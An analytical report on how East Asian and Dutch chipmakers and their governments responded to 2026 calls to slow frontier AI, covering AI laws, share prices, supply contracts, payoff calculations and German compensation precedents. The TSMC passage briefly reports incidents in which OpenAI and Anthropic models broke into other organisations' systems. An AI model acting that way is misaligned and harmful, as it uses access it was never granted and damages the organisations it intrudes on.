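South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI, label some of its output, and manage the risks of "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations have extra safety duties, but the government said at the outset that no existing model met all the conditions for those duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $22,000, and the science ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

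The grace period, which resembles the European delay, is a poor measure of the chaebol's influence. The act's maximum fine is 30 million won, which Samsung takes in as revenue in little more than a second. Small AI companies without legal departments had much more to fear from the act, and start-ups were among those that complained most. The government also had its own reason to be lenient, because President Lee wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. In April 2025, a legislator from his party had proposed delaying the act's regulatory clauses for three years, which would have given companies more relief than they got.

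None of this shows what Samsung or SK hynix wanted, and the act affects them differently. Samsung sells phones with generative AI features and has to label what those features produce. SK hynix sells memory to other companies, and the act imposes almost no duties on it. Its sister company SK Telecom is more exposed because it develops large language models; it also invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023. The strongest evidence of a position on frontier AI would be a request from either group, or from the business associations they help to lead, to raise the 10^26 threshold or drop the duties attached to it. Nobody in South Korea has yet built a model that those duties would cover, so a company that objected to them would probably have a view on frontier AI, while one that asked for more time to label pictures might not.

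### Chey Tae-won on data centres and demand

Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK and the Korean chamber of commerce, has been much more specific about infrastructure than about regulation. On 28 April 2026 he gave a lecture at the National Assembly at the invitation of a Democratic legislator. Ryu Geun-il's newspaper article *No AI power without AI infrastructure* (2026, in Korean) reports Chey as saying that South Korea had about one gigawatt of data-centre capacity, less than 5% of it usable for AI, and needed "at least 10 to 30" gigawatts. SK was building a data centre with Amazon in Ulsan and hoped to bring it to one gigawatt.

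Even 10 gigawatts would be about 200 times the AI capacity Chey described, and 30 would equal almost a third of South Korea's record electricity demand. No company could build on that scale without the state's help with power lines and generation. Chey reminded his audience that the country had invested in heavy industry and broadband before demand for them was certain. SK would gain from both building data centres and selling the memory that goes into them.

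He was promoting AI here and did not ask for any safety rule to be changed. He named safety, along with speed and scale, as one of the basic strategies that new infrastructure would make possible. But promotion can make a later pause harder even if nobody lobbies against it. A government that had paid for power stations and transmission lines to serve 10 gigawatts of data centres would have its own money at risk if demand for AI computing stopped growing.

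In July, just after SK hynix listed shares on the Nasdaq, Chey told Korean correspondents in New York why he expects that demand to continue. He said that AI was still like a child of four or five, that enormous amounts of training would continue until it reached artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level ability, and that new applications would keep appearing. Lee Byung-chul's *AI has changed the chip cycle* (2026, in Korean) also gives a second part of the argument, unrelated to training. As a model handles a long text or conversation, it stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to compute them again. The more people use AI, the more memory these caches take up.

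A halt on frontier training would invalidate the first part of the forecast but little of the second. SK hynix could cite Chey's interview to argue that a halt would ruin its plans, and a minister could cite it to reply that demand from everyday use would keep growing.

Chey was talking to the financial press at the time of a share listing, so his forecast is better evidence of what SK wants investors to believe than of what it wants from the law. He made a similar case a week later at the chamber's annual forum on Jeju island. Kang Jun-hyuk's *Don't sell SK hynix, hold it* (2026, in Korean) reports that he advised people to hold SK hynix shares rather than trade them, after the price had fallen from a peak of nearly 3 million won to below 1.9 million. He also suggested that South Korea look for a niche in infrastructure, for instance by exporting computing capacity, instead of competing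 with the United States and China on the quality or price of AI models. That strategy would tie more of the economy to the growth of AI computing. It would also give the country less reason to object to a limit on how capable models may become, as long as people kept using them.

Chey's public statements make SK's hopes for AI fairly clear, but we can't infer Samsung's from them, because the two companies compete and the chamber represents thousands of others. Samsung has also backed an AI developer, Mistral, but that investment doesn't show what rules Samsung would accept for such companies.

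### TSMC and Taiwan's AI Basic Act

TSMC's position is the hardest of the four to determine. Taiwan's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets out principles such as transparency, privacy and accountability. It directs the government to support AI research and infrastructure, and the digital ministry to design risk categories. It contains no fines, no limits on training and no duty to track chips, so TSMC had little to gain by asking for changes.

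Public silence about such a law would therefore not mean that TSMC accepts AI regulation in general or that it had no influence. TSMC has a cabinet minister on its board, so it can raise a concern without writing an open letter.

The act's lack of hardware rules should not be read as a sign of TSMC's influence, though. The EU's much stricter law does not restrict the production of AI chips either, and no European company is nearly as important to its home economy as TSMC is to Taiwan's. Legislators in both places were focused on how AI affects the people it is used on. A Taiwanese bill that required chipmakers to record where their AI processors end up would be a real test of TSMC's position, because the company would then have customers' secrets and possibly orders to protect. If TSMC still said nothing in public, evidence of its influence would most likely be found in the changes officials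 made to the draft before it reached the legislature.

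## How companies and governments answered the September 2026 calls to slow AI

Nobody has yet asked Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands to limit AI chips. Amodei came closest in his essay of 12 September 2026, in which he urged the leading laboratories to slow down. He asked nothing of the chip companies and very little of their governments. Investors sold chip shares anyway on the next trading day, and the South Korean and Taiwanese governments both replied publicly within five days.

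### Chip shares, 11–17 September

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay on the Saturday it appeared, and Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it was focusing on safety. On Monday 14 September, shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment group with a large stake in OpenAI, fell by more than 10%, according to Chan's *Asian shares are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge* (2026). Samsung lost 4.1% that day, SK hynix 6.4% and TSMC 1.2%, as Park Ji-eun reported in *AI chiefs call for pacing, chip industry hears "send more"* (2026, in Korean). In Amsterdam, ASML and two smaller chip-equipment makers fell by up to about 5% in early trading, according to ANP's *Chipbedrijven omlaag op beurs na oproep om AI-opmars te vertragen* (2026).

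Investors were also worried about oil and interest rates that Monday. Saudi Arabia had shut a major oil pipeline after an attack, and Brent crude rose 3.2% to about $108 a barrel. New US inflation figures had made an interest-rate rise that week look more likely. Sung Jin-woo's *Kospi falls through 6,700* (2026, in Korean) reports that traders put the odds at 87%, up from about 60%, and that the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5%. Higher rates hurt chipmakers in particular because many of their customers borrow to build data centres.

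Korean chip shares began to fall the day before the essay came out. The table combines Sung's closing prices with those in two Korean reports by Yoon Hee-sung, *Kospi slumps on oil and interest rates* (2026) and *Kospi withstands US rate rise but closes lower* (2026).

| Closing price in won | 10 September | 11 September | 14 September | 17 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics | 269,000 | 259,500 | 249,000 | 252,500 |
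| SK hynix | 1,853,000 | 1,812,000 | 1,697,000 | 1,745,000 |

Nearly half of Samsung's loss over the two trading days, and about a quarter of SK hynix's, came on the Friday, before Amodei had published anything.

Comparing the chipmakers with other Korean companies gives a rough idea of how much of Monday's fall the call explains. Shares in the carmaker Hyundai Motor fell 2.9% that day. If the wider market gloom also lowered the chipmakers' shares by 2.9%, the call lowered Samsung's by about one more percentage point and SK hynix's by about three and a half. The estimate is crude, since bank shares rose on the same news about interest rates and Hyundai may have had problems unrelated to the wider market. But Lee Kyung-min, an analyst at Daishin Securities whom Sung quotes, similarly thought that Amodei's remarks had hurt sentiment towards chips, while interest rates and the Middle East pulled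 down the rest of the market.

By Thursday 17 September, the day after the United States raised interest rates, Samsung had recovered a third of Monday's loss and SK hynix about two-fifths. Both fell further in the mid-October sell-off over CoreWeave's debts. Investors seem to have worried more about a large buyer of AI chips failing to pay its bills than about the laboratories restraining themselves.

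In Monday's sell-off, foreigners sold a net 3.3 trillion won of shares on South Korea's main market, their fourth straight day of selling, while Korean individuals bought almost 3 trillion won. Household savers therefore took on more of the risk that an AI slowdown would hurt chip shares, in the same week that their government had to state its position on one.

### What the companies said about orders

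The first Korean responses came from unnamed people in the industry. One told Park Ji-eun that customers kept asking for more memory and showed no sign of cutting orders. Another thought it hard to argue that the debate alone had changed demand, but wanted to keep watching customers' production plans and data-centre building, according to Kwon Seo-a's *Will Anthropic's "AI brake" shake HBM demand?* (2026, in Korean). Chip industry sources in Taipei likewise expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep rising, according to Liu's *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* (2026).

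A senior TSMC executive spoke that week about using AI at work, but not about the calls to slow it. On 15 September the chairman, C.C. Wei, and the co-chief operating officer, Y.J. Mii, took part in a careers forum at National Taiwan University, where a student asked how companies use AI at work. Mii compared AI to a "three-year-old superman", very strong but unaware of the damage it could do and unable to tell right from wrong. ITHome's *TSMC's COO says AI is like a three-year-old superman* (2026, in Chinese) reports that he was explaining why TSMC is careful about letting AI near its research secrets. He mentioned incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems.

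Mii also said that AI was not yet much help in developing TSMC's next processes, A14 and A10, because the obstacles include a shortage of advanced equipment. He said little about the wider argument over AI risk. His remark described a rule for employees, though it is sometimes quoted as if TSMC had sided with Amodei. It does suggest that at least one of TSMC's leaders would not find the case for caution absurd.

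TSMC's fullest answer came with its quarterly results on 15 October. It told investors that it had seen no sign of weaker demand and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. It kept its plan to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. Park Ji-eun's *TSMC sees "no sign at all" of weaker chip demand* (2026, in Korean) reports that the company checks its customers' forecasts by looking at the cloud companies' capital spending and finances, whether their data centres are being built, and whether those sites will have electricity. It had sent a team to the United States to check in person. TSMC was responding to several worries, mainly about money and power supply, and the proposed AI slowdown was only one of them. Chip shares across Asia fell sharply that day.

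All these statements are sales forecasts. A minister can infer from them that the companies do not expect to lose orders soon because of the call, but not whether they would like the government to oppose it. The same is true of Samsung's October forecast that competition for AI leadership would raise spending. Even Chey Tae-won, whose bullish July forecast was based partly on years of continued training, does not seem to have argued publicly in September that laboratories should keep up their pace.

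### The one company that objected outright

Nvidia was the clear opponent among chip companies. On 14 September its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was on stage at a conference in the United States when President Trump phoned him. According to Kwon, Trump said that China might be involved in the effort to slow AI and that "we" would not let it happen. Huang replied that he would not let it happen either. At another event the next day, Huang called safety an engineering problem and said there was no need to choose between safety and speed. A few days before Amodei's essay, he had suggested that talk of AI danger was helping to sell cybersecurity products.

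TSMC, SK hynix, Samsung and ASML do not appear to have joined him in public, and they may have seen no point in doing so. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that when a whole group would gain from some effort, the member with the most at stake tends to make it, while the smaller members let it act for them. The four are large companies, but any campaign by Nvidia to keep AI spending high also protects orders for TSMC's processors, SK hynix's and Samsung's memory and, eventually, ASML's machines. Nvidia is also American, so it can make its case on American AI policy to a president who takes its side. A Korean or Taiwanese company that did the same would risk looking like a foreign supplier trying to block a safety measure to protect its sales.

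### Seoul: a follower cannot afford to slow down

Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's deputy prime minister and science minister, replied in a social media post on 16 September. Ahn Se-jun's *AI needs responsibility for speed, not speed control* (2026, in Korean) sets out Bae's argument. Bae accepted that the investment race, the use of data and the unpredictable risks of powerful AI deserved serious thought. But he wrote that South Korea was in no position to slow down now, because countries with frontier AI would pull ahead of the others in industry, the economy and security. Slowing down would therefore have quite different consequences for a country that is behind than for one that leads.

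Deputy prime minister Bae wanted the country to move beyond large language models, first to models that understand images and then to models that can direct a machine's actions. He also wanted faster work on safeguards, because he thought the country needed both an accelerator and working brakes. Park Jong-jin's *Deputy prime minister Bae says "no" to pacing AI* (2026, in Korean) described his post as making acceleration official policy.

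Two weeks later the presidential committee on national AI strategy held a seminar on the slowdown, and its leaders came to the same conclusion. Seo Hyo-bin's *Safe frontier AI capability is a necessity, says Ha Jung-woo* (2026, in Korean) reports that most of the discussion concerned what would happen if South Korea slowed down by itself. Kim Sung-hoon, who runs the Korean AI developer Upstage, said slowing down alone would make the gap with the American companies permanent and deepen the country's dependence on them. He argued that South Korea should first build AI that can improve itself, and only then consider slowing down in line with the rest of the world. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's full-time vice-chairman, said the country needed safe frontier AI to become one of the top three AI powers and secure an irreplaceable place in the AI supply chain.

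Bae and Ha both responded to something Amodei had not proposed. His proposal concerned companies at or near the frontier, and no Korean company is there yet. By Bae's own reasoning, South Korea should welcome a slowdown by the American laboratories, because it would have more time to catch up. He neither drew nor rejected that conclusion, so his post leaves Seoul free to support limits that apply only to the leading companies.

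### Taipei: customers still want chips

Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan, replied on 17 September. Its spokeswoman, Lee Hui-chih, said developing and using AI remained an important global trend. She said the government would continue its ten new AI infrastructure projects and keep Taiwan's key position in the world's AI supply chain, and she repeated Premier Cho Jung-tai's slogan that computing power is national power. The economics ministry added that customer demand was still strong. Hsieh Li-hui's *Cabinet says AI remains a major global trend* (2026, in Chinese) reports both statements.

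Lee also mentioned safety, mainly by listing the principles in the AI Basic Act. Su Chen-kang, a deputy head of the National Science and Technology Council, said the government would take two years to set up rules for managing AI risks and data. He thought Taiwan should build on its strength in chips, and promised that officials would monitor and respond to international developments.

Taiwan's government gave a vaguer reply than South Korea's. Its officials described the state of the market and said that existing policy would continue. None of them is reported to have said that a slowdown would be wrong or that Taiwan would refuse to take part in one. They may have been vague out of prudence, since Taiwan sells chips to companies on both sides of the argument and depends on an American president who had already made his view clear.

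### The Hague: no reply on record

Neither the Dutch cabinet, parliament nor ASML seems to have taken a public position on the September call, although a remark in a committee or an interview could easily have gone unnoticed. The Dutch news agency ANP covered the call as a stock market story.

The silence is more interesting because the Dutch did speak out about the MATCH Act in the same months. ASML's finance chief criticised the bill on the company's results day in October, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026). In December parliament and the cabinet both appealed to Congress, and Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) called it unusual for the Dutch parliament to address another country's legislators directly.

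ASML and the Dutch government can evidently protest loudly when they expect a loss. But the MATCH Act is a bill that names ASML's products and is close to a vote, while Amodei's proposal was an essay about other companies' software. The contrast shows how much the kind of measure matters, but not that the Dutch would accept a slowdown if a government proposed one.

### Sorting the official reasons

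The table sorts what officials said, as the press reported it, by the kind of reason they gave.

| Official | Catching up in AI | Chips and exports | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bae, 16 September | Main reason | Not reported | Countries without frontier AI would fall behind | Safeguards should speed up too |
| Ha, 1 October | Main reason: joining the top three | An irreplaceable place in the supply chain | Not reported | Frontier AI must be safe |
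| Executive Yuan, 17 September | A national AI capability of Taiwan's own | Main reason: Taiwan's place in the supply chain | Strategic autonomy in AI | The AI Basic Act's principles |
| Economics ministry, 17 September | Not reported | Strong customer demand | Not reported | Not reported |
| Science council, 17 September | Not reported | Building on the lead in chips | Not reported | Two years to set up risk rules |

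South Korean officials talked mostly about the AI models they want Korean companies to build, and Taiwanese officials about the chips Taiwan sells. The Koreans said much less about chips, even though Samsung and SK hynix lost far more on the stock market on 14 September than TSMC did.

Officials in Seoul and Taipei mention safety, always as something to pursue alongside development. None is reported to have called the dangers Amodei described imaginary, whereas Trump, according to Park Ji-eun, called the worries exaggerated.

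### Who disagreed

Disagreement within South Korea was mild. At the Korean seminar, Choi Dae-seon, head of an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University in Seoul, criticised the AI Basic Act for sorting AI by field of use and training computation. He argued that frontier models are becoming so general and hard to predict that neither criterion captures their risks well, and he asked the government to consider new technical and legal measures. Lee Han-ul, of the AI security company AIM Intelligence, wanted South Korea to be able to test and control AI models independently while working with other countries. According to Seo, neither called for Korean developers to slow down.

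In Taiwan, Chiang Tai-chin of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a think tank in Taipei, came closer to agreeing with Amodei. Two days before the cabinet's reply, he said on an online programme that the laboratory chiefs' worries were not baseless and that speed was itself a source of risk. Newtalk's *Three AI giants call for brakes* (2026, in Chinese) reports that he cited a fall in the energy needed to produce one token, the small unit of text that language models work with, from about 42,000 joules in 2014 to 0.4 joules in 2024. This fall shows how fast the hardware has improved but is little evidence of whether the models are dangerous.

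His more useful warning was that Taiwan may lose in the long run if it only supplies computing performance and stays out of discussions about rules and risk. Officials could accept that argument without taking any position on how dangerous AI is. Taiwan's factories would be central to any limit on chips, so its government has an obvious interest in helping to write one.

### Why the companies had little reason to fight

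Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC could stay calm partly because their customers had already committed to buying from them. Under a long-term supply agreement, a buyer reserves a volume of memory for several years and sometimes guarantees a minimum payment. Samsung said in July that it planned to sell 60–70% of its memory capacity this way. It had signed agreements with the five largest data-centre customers, which the industry believes are Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, and was negotiating with five more large buyers. SK hynix had agreements with about ten customers.

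The American memory makers show how firm such contracts can be. According to Park Ji-eun, Micron had signed 16, some running to 2030, and 14 of them guaranteed it at least about $100 billion in revenue. SanDisk, which makes flash memory, had already committed about half its output for the 2027 financial year and two-thirds for 2028.

All these deals were in place before Amodei wrote his essay. Most of the buyers are cloud companies, which rent computing power to many users besides the frontier laboratories. If a laboratory delayed training its next model by a few months, the cloud company would still owe Samsung for the memory.

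Demand for running existing models, which a slowdown would not restrict, also protects chip companies. Park Ji-eun reports that GF Securities, a Chinese broker, expected this demand to continue and that its supply-chain checks found shortages in factories, packaging, memory and circuit-board materials. Bank of America called the September argument over slowing AI "noise" beside the long-term trend in AI investment. Brokers in Seoul mostly agreed. Lee Ja-kyung's *AI pacing debate hits Samsung and SK hynix* (2026, in Korean) reports that they saw a change of mood but no damage to the business, and that the biggest cloud companies had raised their spending plans for the following year.

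Politics also made a slowdown look unlikely. Trump had promised to stop it within two days. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said the laboratories' request for room under competition law to coordinate on safety deserved great suspicion. Bank of America compared the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might prefer to go slower but none can safely do so first. A company that expects a proposal to fail has no reason to spend money or risk goodwill opposing it.

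Kwon also reports that some observers suspected the laboratories wanted to slow the race because they were struggling to pay for processors and data centres. If so, a slowdown would be a way to buy fewer chips, and the chipmakers should have worried more than they did. Kwon found no sign that talk of safety had led the big technology companies to cut their investment.

The contracts protect chipmakers much less well against a general fall in AI spending. *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (Lee Min-hyung, 2026) reports that by 20 November, Samsung's shares had lost about 33% in three months and SK hynix's about 34%. Jim Handy, an American memory analyst, told Lee that if cloud companies spent less, memory prices could eventually return to their 2024 levels. A customer that no longer needs the memory it ordered will ask for easier terms, and a supplier that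 wants the next order may well agree. The companies' calm in September therefore depended on the boom. They could respond much more angrily to the same call during a slump, when a slowdown might eliminate their remaining orders.

### How much influence the answers reveal

Seoul's reply gives little support to the view that chip companies lead the government's AI policy. Bae worried that Korean laboratories would build weaker models, whereas someone speaking for Samsung and SK hynix would more naturally have worried that American laboratories would buy fewer chips. President Lee had also set the goal of making Korea a top-three AI power well before September, so nobody needed to persuade the government to pursue it.

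AI developers probably had the best access to the government on this subject. Bae ran LG's AI research laboratory before he joined the government, and Ha led AI research at Naver, the country's largest internet company. In 2025 the government chose Upstage as one of five teams to build a national AI model with state support, and a year later Upstage's chief executive argued against a slowdown at the committee's seminar. Press reports of the seminar name no speaker from Samsung or SK hynix. But SK Telecom, SK hynix's sister company, was also one of the five teams, so the SK group had an interest in Bae's policy apart from its memory sales.

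It is harder to tell whether TSMC influenced Taiwan's response. When asked about AI safety, the economics ministry pointed to customer demand, which is the reason a chip company would give, and TSMC told its investors much the same a month later. But the ministry's job is to support industry and exports, so it would probably have said this even if TSMC had never expressed a view. The cabinet also has its own money invested in the company.

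Washington's influence is no easier to isolate. Trump spoke two days before Bae and three days before the Executive Yuan, and both governments have strong reasons not to cross him, but neither is reported to have cited him. The company-led, state-led and Washington-led views all predict that Seoul and Taipei would respond coolly, because in September 2026 the companies, their governments and the White House each had reasons to dislike a slowdown. The two governments' responses would have been much more revealing if Trump had supported Amodei.

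It is unclear whether Samsung, SK hynix or TSMC spoke privately to ministers about the call before the governments replied. They had the opportunity, since a Taiwanese minister sits on TSMC's board and the Korean companies were in regular contact with the industry ministry over the law on special zones. On the day of Bae's post, Newsway reported that SK hynix was discussing whether to lease Intel's plant in Ohio and make memory there, partly because Washington was pressing for more American production. The company might soon need the Korean government's goodwill for this, because Korean rules on protecting chip technology could be an obstacle.

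## Resist, dilute or demand payment: which course would pay the companies

The chip companies could stay out of the September debate because the slowdown Amodei proposed would have cost them little. A pause that cut their orders would force them to decide what to ask of their governments. Resisting the pause could spare a company the whole loss but would probably fail. Weakening it would prevent part of the loss. Compensation would leave the pause intact and move some of its cost to taxpayers.

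### What each course would look like

The simplest way for a government to resist is to refuse to sign. It could also sign and then leave its export law unchanged, keep inspectors out of the factories or withhold sales records. Taiwan could hardly sign as an ordinary party, so it would have to resist in these quieter ways. The company would help by telling ministers which investments it would cancel and by paying for a public campaign.

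A government that preferred dilution would sign the agreement and then bargain over exemptions. The most valuable one would probably cover orders placed before a certain date. Companies with years of orders would want this because their supply contracts, which protect them under a slowdown, commonly release both sides if the law bans delivery.

Chipmakers would also want to exempt chips that run existing models. But most AI processors, and the memory beside them, can be used for both training and running models, so nobody at the factory could tell which to exempt. Inspectors would have to check the chips in the data centre, which would suit the chipmakers because the duty would then fall on their customers. A long phase-in would also help them by giving buyers time to stock up.

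Compensation can take several forms. Cash is the simplest, but voters notice it. Tax relief is worth most to a company that still has profits to tax. The state can guarantee purchases of chips that nobody else is allowed to buy, perhaps for public data centres open to inspectors. It can also guarantee loans, promising to repay the bank if the company cannot, which costs little unless borrowers default. Finally, it can pay indirectly, as the Netherlands did for ASML by funding roads, homes and training through Project Beethoven.

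### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a pause would cost a company 100, in any unit of money. The expected gain from each course is its chance of success multiplied by what success is worth, minus the cost of trying.

| Course | Chance of success | Value of success | Cost of trying | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | 0.05 | 100 | 3 | 2 |
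| Dilute | 0.5 | 60 | 1 | 29 |
| Seek payment | 0.4 | 30 | 1 | 11 |

Resisting offers the largest prize, 100, but the smallest expected gain. With a campaign cost of 3, it would beat dilution, which is worth 29, only if its chance of success exceeded 0.32. It would beat payment if that chance exceeded 0.14. Reducing the campaign's cost would make little difference, because even free resistance would be worth only 5.

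The chances in the table show how much the company's own effort changes the likelihood of each outcome. If a pause already has a 90% chance of failing, a campaign against it can raise that chance by at most 10 percentage points.

A company can also seek both dilution and payment. If the two efforts succeed or fail independently and the state pays 30% of the remaining loss, the possible payment is 12 if dilution succeeds, since that leaves a loss of 40, and 30 if it fails. The expected gain is 0.5 × 60, plus 0.4 × 21 (the average of 12 and 30), minus 2 for both efforts, or 36.4. That is less than 40, the sum of the two separate gains, because each exemption shrinks the loss the company can ask the state to cover.

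Outright resistance is harder to combine with the other two courses, because a ministry that has just fought a company's public campaign is less likely to consult that company on exemptions. A company could still hint at resistance in order to get better exemptions.

### What would change the ranking

Resistance would be worth more to a company whose home government could veto the pause. Suppose the pause could not work without the Netherlands, and the Dutch government was willing to stay out, so that the chance of stopping it rose to 0.4. Resisting would be worth 37, more than dilution in the table. But the other countries would probably rather grant exemptions than lose the agreement. If the veto also raised the chance of dilution to 0.8, dilution would be worth 47 and would still come first. The veto is therefore most useful as a threat. But the government holds it, and might trade it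 for something the company does not want.

American backing for the pause would have the opposite effect. If it cut the chance of successful resistance to 0.01, the company would lose 2 by resisting. It should reduce the chance of successful dilution less, because in the disputes over sales to China, companies and their governments usually won delay and narrower rules rather than a refusal. Even at a chance of 0.4, dilution would bring the company 23.

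A limit on chip production could change how the three courses rank. Suppose it raised the company's loss to 400. If exemptions and payments grew in proportion, dilution would still be worth the most. But a strict limit on AI chips would leave little room for exemptions. If dilution had a 0.3 chance of success and saved only 80, it would be worth 23. A payment of 120 with a 0.4 chance would be worth 47, and resistance would be worth 17. Resistance would now need only a 0.125 chance of success to match payment, so companies would fight this kind of pause much more readily.

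That result assumes that the state can afford to pay, which is doubtful in the two countries where the companies matter most. The table below assumes that a limit halves each company's net profit for a year and that the state covers 30% of the loss. Annual profit before the limit is taken as four times the profit for the record third quarter of 2026. The budgets are approximate central government totals for 2026.

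| Company | Lost profit in a year | State pays 30% | Share of annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung and SK hynix | 230 trillion won | 69 trillion won | 9–10% of about 728 trillion won |
| TSMC | NT$1.5 trillion | NT$458 billion | about 15% of about NT$3 trillion |
| ASML | €9.9 billion | €3 billion | less than 1% |

The same limit would cut the tax these companies pay, so Seoul and Taipei would have to fund compensation while their revenue was falling. The size of TSMC and the Korean companies gives them structural power but makes them too expensive to compensate. If the state in the example could pay only 40 of the 400, seeking payment would be worth 15, less than either resisting or diluting. Large companies would then have to rely on exemptions or on payment from abroad.

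### How the four companies differ

ASML has the best chance of turning a veto into exemptions, because nobody can build a leading-edge chip plant without its EUV machines. It would probably ask first to keep servicing the machines it has sold and to deliver those already ordered. Its weakness is that American export law can cover its machines whatever the Dutch government decides. The Dutch state could afford to compensate it, but would need the European Commission's permission.

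TSMC has far less to gain from resisting a pause that Washington supports. Taiwan depends on American arms, and TSMC's access to the American market now depends on what it builds there. According to Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin, Taiwanese companies investing in the United States may import, duty-free, goods worth up to 2.5 times their investment (SETN, *US plans chip tariffs again*, 2026, in Chinese). If Taiwan refused to join an American-led pause, it could put that allowance at risk.

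TSMC would do better to work through its customers, most of whom are American, to dilute AI policy in Washington. Those customers may not all want the same thing, though. *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* (Hsiao, 2026) points out that a coordinated slowdown could ease the financial pressure on AI laboratories. Nvidia and Apple would be more dependable allies, since they earn money from the chips TSMC makes for them.

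An exemption for existing orders would help SK hynix most, because its long-term agreements could then delay much of its loss for two years. SK hynix is also the company most likely to want help with borrowing, because it plans to build so much. Lenders would closely scrutinize a half-built memory plant if a limit had just been placed on its product.

Samsung has more ways to adjust. It can move some production from HBM to ordinary memory for phones and computers, though it would earn less. To keep that option, it would want a definition of AI memory that excluded other kinds. It also still earns enough for tax relief to be worthwhile. The two Korean companies might therefore ask Seoul for different things, and ministers could play one against the other.

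### What Germany paid to close power stations

Germany has twice paid companies to stop a profitable activity that its government considered harmful. The first case was nuclear power. A 2002 law gave each reactor a fixed allowance of electricity that it could still generate. Parliament extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed the extension after the Fukushima disaster in 2011 and set final closing dates, the last at the end of 2022. Some operators could no longer use up their allowances, and some had already invested in the extension.

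The reactor operators sued, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in December 2016 that Germany could close the reactors but owed the companies appropriate compensation. In September 2020 the court ruled that parliament's first attempt to provide it was inadequate. Under the 2021 settlement, described in the German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*, the state would pay about €2.428 billion, and the companies would drop every case and start no new ones.

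According to Clean Energy Wire, a news service on energy policy, Swedish state-owned Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's subsidiary €42.5 million. About €2.3 billion of the total was for electricity the companies could no longer generate, at €33.22 per megawatt-hour, and the rest was for wasted investment.

Vattenfall had also taken Germany to international arbitration, where it reportedly claimed almost €4.7 billion, according to Greentech Media. It settled for about 30% of that. Its chief executive, Anna Borg, said the terms reflected a conservative reading of the court decisions but were "in the end" acceptable, and she welcomed the end of costly disputes. RWE (2021) noted that the settlement had taken ten years.

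At an interest rate of 5%, a payment of 30 that arrives after ten years is worth about 18 today. This delay would reduce the value of seeking payment in the original example from 11 to about 6.

In the second case, coal, the government negotiated before anyone could win in court. It had just lost a decade of litigation over nuclear power and had good reason to pay to avoid more. In 2021 it signed a contract with RWE and the owner of LEAG. Both RWE and LEAG burn lignite, a soft brown coal. RWE would get €2.6 billion and LEAG up to €1.75 billion. A legal analysis on Lexxion, a publisher specialising in European state aid law, argues that the nuclear defeat should weigh heavily in judging whether these sums were reasonable.

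Even a willing government could not pay at once. EU law generally forbids state aid to companies unless it has a good public reason, as DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* explains. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) cleared Germany's payment to RWE in December 2023. Clearance for LEAG's payment took until November 2025, after the German parliament had changed the contract to meet the European Commission's objections, according to Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025). A Dutch payment to ASML would have to pass the same test.

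The LEAG terms are the more useful model for chips. About €1.2 billion covers the costs that remain after mining ends, and up to €550 million is conditional, according to Nordot's *EU green-lights German government compensation for coal phase-out*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* adds that an approved formula will determine the company's forgone profits. A chip agreement could likewise pay fixed sums for idle plants and laid-off workers at once, but pay for lost profit only if the loss occurred, since nobody can know in advance what memory chips would have sold for in 2029.

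### Would chip companies have a legal claim?

The German nuclear companies had an unusually strong case, because a law had promised that they could generate a fixed amount of electricity and a later law took part of it away. No government has promised TSMC or SK hynix that they can make a set number of AI chips. They would have to argue that a pause deprived them of property, such as a factory they could no longer use, and judges are usually less sympathetic to claims for sales that a company expected to make.

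In 2022 a court in The Hague set a discouraging precedent for chip companies when it rejected claims by RWE and the German utility Uniper over a Dutch ban on coal power from 2030. The judges found that the companies could have foreseen stricter climate rules and had about ten years to adapt. A chip company that won a long phase-in might therefore weaken its later claim to compensation. ASML would also have trouble arguing that it could not have foreseen new limits on its exports.

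Samsung and SK hynix may be better placed to claim compensation. South Korea's constitution requires just compensation when the state takes or restricts private property for public need, although the courts would have to decide whether a limit on production counts as such a restriction. Foreign shareholders could also try arbitration under investment treaties, as the American fund Elliott did against South Korea over the 2015 merger of two Samsung companies.

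If the companies lack a strong legal claim, payment depends on politics. Ministers might pay to keep plants open, to protect suppliers or to get an agreement through parliament. They could also stop paying when those reasons faded, which is much harder once a court has ruled in the companies' favour.

### How DuPont came to support a limit on its own product

The American chemical company DuPont had no evident legal claim to compensation for the ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and no government paid it. It still came to support the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited these chemicals because they destroy the ozone layer. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) attribute this change largely to DuPont's commercial interests.

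DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. When two chemists published the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer in 1974, the company asked for two or three years of research before any regulation, and warned that the industries concerned employed more than 200,000 Americans. But consumers turned against aerosol sprays, and federal agencies moved to ban CFCs in them. This left the industry with too many plants and thin profits for the next decade.

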